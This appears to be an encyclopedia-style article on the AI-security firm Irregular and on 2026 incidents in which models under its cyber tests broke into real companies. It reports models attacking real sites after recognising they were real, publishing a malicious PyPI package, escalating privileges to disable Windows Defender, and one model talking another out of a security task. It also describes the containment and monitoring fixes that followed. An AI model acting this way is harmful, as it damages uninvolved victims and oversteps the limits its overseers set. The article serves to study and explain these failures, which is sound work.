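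Lahav expects anomaly detection to fail as a defence. This software learns what normal activity looks like on a network and raises an alarm when something differs. It needs a stable baseline, which is hard to establish when agents behave unpredictably and change how they communicate.

Lahav recommends that companies treat agents as a kind of insider risk, giving each one an identity and limited permissions, but he calls this only the first step. In one of his company's simulations, two models from different developers were working on a critical security task when one decided it had done enough and persuaded the other to take a break too. Access controls wouldn't have prevented this, because neither model needed extra permission to stop working.

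In his most detailed example, an attacker gets into a company's Slack, its internal messaging system, and tells an AI assistant that manages the company's files to download a file, whatever it takes. The assistant isn't allowed to download anything, and Microsoft's Windows Defender blocks it. The assistant then searches the files it can read and finds a password someone left in one of them. It uses the password to gain more and more access until it has administrator privileges, then shuts down Defender and downloads the file.

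Lahav stressed that this happened in a "toy environment" and that he didn't expect to see it outside the laboratory yet. The attacker's instructions were forceful and the password could be found, so the test shows only that such an attack is possible, not how likely it is. He expected it to become a real problem within one to three years if defences didn't improve.

Lahav concluded that security may turn into "an issue of reliability and control". In the simulation, Microsoft's software worked until the company's own assistant turned it off. On this view, a business has to control what its AI does as well as keep intruders out, and he thinks the two jobs will increasingly overlap.

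Lahav said models could already help criminals trick old people out of their savings, but couldn't yet cause "extreme harm", such as cutting off power to whole cities. He wanted labs to measure progress closely and prepare defences, but not to deploy them too early, because unnecessary restrictions would make useful products worse. He also partly disagreed with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who had predicted that companies would need 100 security agents for every agent doing other work. Lahav, who admitted he was biased, agreed that companies would need many security agents, but thought developers could also make the models themselves safer.

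He was similarly restrained in June 2026, when University of Toronto researchers announced a prototype AI worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Older worms relied on particular flaws, so a patch could stop them. This one used a freely available AI model to devise a new attack for each machine. The researchers tested it only on an isolated network. Nicolas Papernot, who led the team, said that stopping such a worm would require a perfectly secure system, which was not feasible.

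Lahav told The New York Times, in a story reprinted by The Star as *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), that there was usually "a meaningful gap" between the laboratory and serious damage in the world. He said AI systems were "unpredictable and clumsy" and that their odd behaviour could set off alarms. His company's later tests partly support this, because GPT-6 Astra solved every short task on network attacks but only about half of the evasion tasks. But that is still a high success rate for a worm that can try thousands of machines. Lahav also warned that AI would keep improving, and advised companies to use it to find and patch their flaws.

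### Whether the tests measure risk

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) challenges the kind of testing that Irregular sells. It argues that a model's abilities can't by themselves show how dangerous it is, because some abilities could do far more harm than others. It also notes that researchers have put considerable effort into studying AI abilities that never became practical threats. A model might pass a difficult test but make little difference to crime, for example because criminals already have easier methods.

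Some of Irregular's later work partly answers this. Expected cost per success gives some idea of who could afford an attack, and FrontierCyber shows whether a model can break into products that people use. CyScenarioBench is meant to show whether a model could guide a beginner through an attack they couldn't manage alone. But the company concedes that tests often miss the cost of getting past live defences, and none of its scores estimates how many people would attempt an attack or how much damage they would do.

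## The 2026 test incidents and Lahav's response

Between January and July 2026, models that Irregular was testing broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed these cases one after another from July to September. Lahav then had to explain how a company that tests models for dangerous hacking skills had left them connected to the internet.

### Anthropic's first three cases

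On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test was not one of Irregular's, but the disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic started on 23 July, found three cases by the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. It published them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

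All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises in Irregular's environments. In its instructions, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online. The instructions also didn't limit where the model could look for the flag.

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.7 had done the most serious damage. The exercise's invented target had the same name as a real website. In four runs the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took login details and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in September that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In each run the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it continued the attack.

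Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its exercise that told staff to install a software package that didn't exist. The model wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public library most people use to install Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems.

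The third was an unreleased model that Anthropic used for research. When it couldn't reach its target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and did not put all the blame on its contractor. It wrote that either company could have checked the connections beforehand, watched the tests as they ran or read the logs more carefully. A month later, Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence.

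### OpenAI and Meta

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had been involved too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that a model had attacked a real website with the same name as its invented target, then used credentials it found to operate the site. OpenAI also blamed a misconfigured environment and said it would keep working with Irregular.

Meta followed a day later, and its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also attacked a real company whose website shared the invented target's name, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). EconoTimes reported that Meta later said the attack happened in early July and that the model had changed the site's database.

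In these attacks, models from three competing labs probably broke into the same little-known website. Irregular later wrote that several customers' models had targeted one domain.

Irregular's spokesperson would not tell reporters whether any other customers were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

### Irregular's account

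Irregular gave its own account on 14 August in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It focused on the exercise with the matching name, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company database. Staff normally check that an invented name doesn't belong to anyone, but they missed this one because the real domain was "not widely known". The model's instructions gave the target's addresses inside the simulation, and in most runs the model stayed within the simulation.

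The company argued that there was one underlying issue, which it had fixed before Anthropic's disclosure. It also said realistic tests sometimes need internet access because real attackers have it. Customers usually want results within 48 to 72 hours, and the work involves thousands of simulations. The break-ins were hard to spot because they tended to come hundreds of steps into a test, in logs already full of attacks the model was supposed to make.

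The point about realism is reasonable in general, but it doesn't excuse these cases. OpenAI wrote that its tests were "intended to be isolated", and Irregular called the internet access unintentional. In late July, Britain's AISI gave models internet access on purpose, and its staff found 19 cases of models going beyond what they were allowed to do, two of them involving an OpenAI model. But AISI's security monitoring picked up the activity three days after the test began, and staff contained it within about an hour. The earliest known break-in from an Irregular test happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find it before August.

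### How often it happened

Anthropic's first three cases came from six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. Irregular's figure was fewer than 1 in 10,000 "advanced simulations". The two rates are compatible but measure different things. Anthropic counted runs in which a Claude model broke into a real system, out of all the runs in which Anthropic thought the model could have got online. Irregular counted incidents among its own more complex tests, presumably for all customers, and didn't publish the number of incidents or tests.

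Neither figure measures how often models went astray in the exercise with the matching name, where the rate was probably much higher. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is also not very reassuring when a company runs thousands of simulations before each release.

### The September disclosures

In August, while collecting records for an outside review, Anthropic found a set of test transcripts that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. SecurityWeek reported that Irregular had built this test as well. This brought the total to seven runs and showed that the 141,006 in the first search had not covered all the tests with open connections. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking, and found no further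 cases as serious.

Google confirmed its own cases the same month, after a report in The Wall Street Journal. According to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, Google's Gemini models had broken into three companies during an Irregular test in May but reportedly took no information. Google said it had informed the companies and changed its testing procedures.

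This was awkward for Irregular, which had written in August that it was publishing only after "all relevant customers" had commented, when Google had not yet done so. Irregular may not have known about the Gemini cases then, or it may have been keeping a customer's confidence. Either way, its August post gave readers an incomplete account.

### Was it one issue?

If the issue was the open internet connection, Irregular's claim holds up well. But the company also traced it to "a single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic's first three cases came from three different scenarios. The matching name explains fewer than half of the known cases.

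| Model | What it reached | How it got there |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company | It had the invented target's name |
| OpenAI model | A website | It had the invented target's name |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | A company | It had the invented target's name |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems | They installed its package |
| Anthropic research model | A company | Scan of about 9,000 targets |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside systems | Broke in after failing to abort its task |
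| Gemini | Three companies | Internet searches |

Irregular may have meant only that OpenAI and Meta had run into the same problem as Opus 4.7, which seems to be true. But its post didn't make this clear, and Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve* reported that all the incidents then known had the same origin.

The incidents may have had another problem in common, as Opus 4.7 and the research model both went online after they had trouble with their simulated targets. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each exercise can be solved, because a model with an impossible task tends to look for a way around it. Frenkel reported in *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, a New York Times article from August, that Irregular sometimes sets impossible tasks deliberately to see what a model will try. Irregular's published list of lessons doesn't mention the risk of impossible tasks.

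### The critics

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, found "a lot of marketing spin" in Irregular's post. He told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident" (*Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*). He also thought the company contradicted itself by later mentioning many incidents at several organisations. This second criticism is less convincing, since Irregular was probably including cases elsewhere, such as AISI's.

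Woodward had a stronger case about the matching name. Irregular called it an oversight, said the real domain was obscure and warned that new domains appear constantly. It did not say which of these caused the mistake. Obscurity is a weak excuse anyway, because anyone can check within seconds whether a domain exists.

He also objected to the statement that there was no evidence of a breach at any customer. This was probably true, but the victims weren't customers. He said outsiders couldn't check the post because it gave no dates or total number of incidents. AISI had published both for its own tests.

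Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, called the post "full of excuses". In response to the complaint that monitoring was difficult, Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, said Irregular should have solved that problem before it started selling tests. The Record reported that Irregular hadn't said whether the victims had been told, but Irregular says in the current version of the post that they had.

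Some experts were more forgiving and told CNBC, according to Globes, that the coverage was too dramatic because the models were meant to look for weaknesses. But they too thought monitoring could have caught the open connection in time to stop the tests.

### How far the models were to blame

In July Anthropic called its cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It changed its mind in September. Its researchers had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. They now thought the models had been reckless and had explained away signs that they were online.

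To test this, the researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its original run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped by itself the first time, but it kept going in most of the reruns.

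The researchers also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The open connection made the break-ins possible, but the choice of model affected how likely they were. Irregular's earlier statement that the matching-name incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model may be fair for an easy attack on a badly protected website, but it doesn't hold for the incidents as a whole.

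### What Lahav said

In August, Lahav told The New York Times that Irregular had made an error and that the models had made matters worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. He expected more hacking by AI but thought the same abilities would help people find and fix flaws. "I don't think that we have to be afraid," he said. The Times article wrongly included the Hugging Face break-in among Irregular's tests.

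In June he had told the same newspaper that there was usually a meaningful gap between a laboratory demonstration and serious damage in the world. By then, models in his company's environments had broken into real systems in January, April and May. The gap was narrower than he thought, though the known damage was limited and, by Anthropic's account, Irregular didn't yet know about the open connection when he spoke.

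On 3 November, at Bloomberg Tech in London, Lahav explained the incidents more plainly than his company had in August. According to EconoTimes, which was relaying Bloomberg's report, he said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular had corrected this the same day. He also cited time pressure.

EconoTimes doesn't specify which day he meant. It can't be the day of the first break-in, because the known cases run from January to July. He most likely meant the day Irregular learned of the fault, which was probably 27 July, when Anthropic contacted it. This would fit Irregular's statement that it had fixed the problem before 30 July. A same-day repair was a quick response once the company knew, but the fault had been there for about six months.

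The 48 to 72 hour turnarounds could plausibly explain missing a check once, but they explain missing it in test after test less convincingly. Checking that a machine can't reach the internet is simple, and Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor it was a matter of "basic control measures".

### Changes to the tests

Irregular disabled the exercise with the matching name, expanded its manual review of what models do, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It then cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to Semafor's unnamed source, and planned to keep access off until the company had a new way to contain them. It also promised a white paper on safe testing but had given no publication date by early November.

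Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. By 31 August it had resumed them under new rules for testers:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and testers verify this before each one.
- The model first tries to break out of the environment under close supervision.
- Instructions state which systems the model may attack.
- A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model goes outside those limits.

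The rules also call for instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". An order still applies if the model has been given internet access by mistake, whereas a false statement that it has none may lead it to treat real websites as part of the exercise, as happened in these tests.

### Customers, investors and Congress

The incidents don't seem to have hurt Irregular's business. In Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026), Nevo said the company had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. He gave the interview before Google's cases became public. OpenAI and Anthropic had also said they were still working with Irregular, which supports his claim. The company had 50 employees by then, up from about 45 in August. Nevo had been less upbeat with Calcalist in August, when he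 said that "we still have a lot to improve".

The reported $1.5 billion valuation would be more than triple that of a year earlier. Globes named Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital as the lead investors. The round wasn't final on 23 September, and Irregular didn't comment. Globes thought the publicity had created excitement about the company. Investors may also have reasoned that testing is more necessary when models can break into real companies, even though poor testing had given the models the opportunity to do so.

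US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 7 August about the company's safeguards and monitoring. US Representative Casar (2026) told Anthropic on 2 September that its answers to an earlier letter were insufficient. He asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for reading the logs.

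An outside review could help answer this. In September Anthropic announced that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had agreed to investigate Anthropic's four cases for an initial eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview Anthropic's staff, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement doesn't cover the OpenAI, Meta or Google cases.

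The legal position was unsettled in August. The Record noted that the break-ins could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws because the victims had never agreed to take part in a test. It couldn't establish whether any authority was investigating. Irregular and the three labs then involved didn't answer its question about whether any victims were considering legal action.
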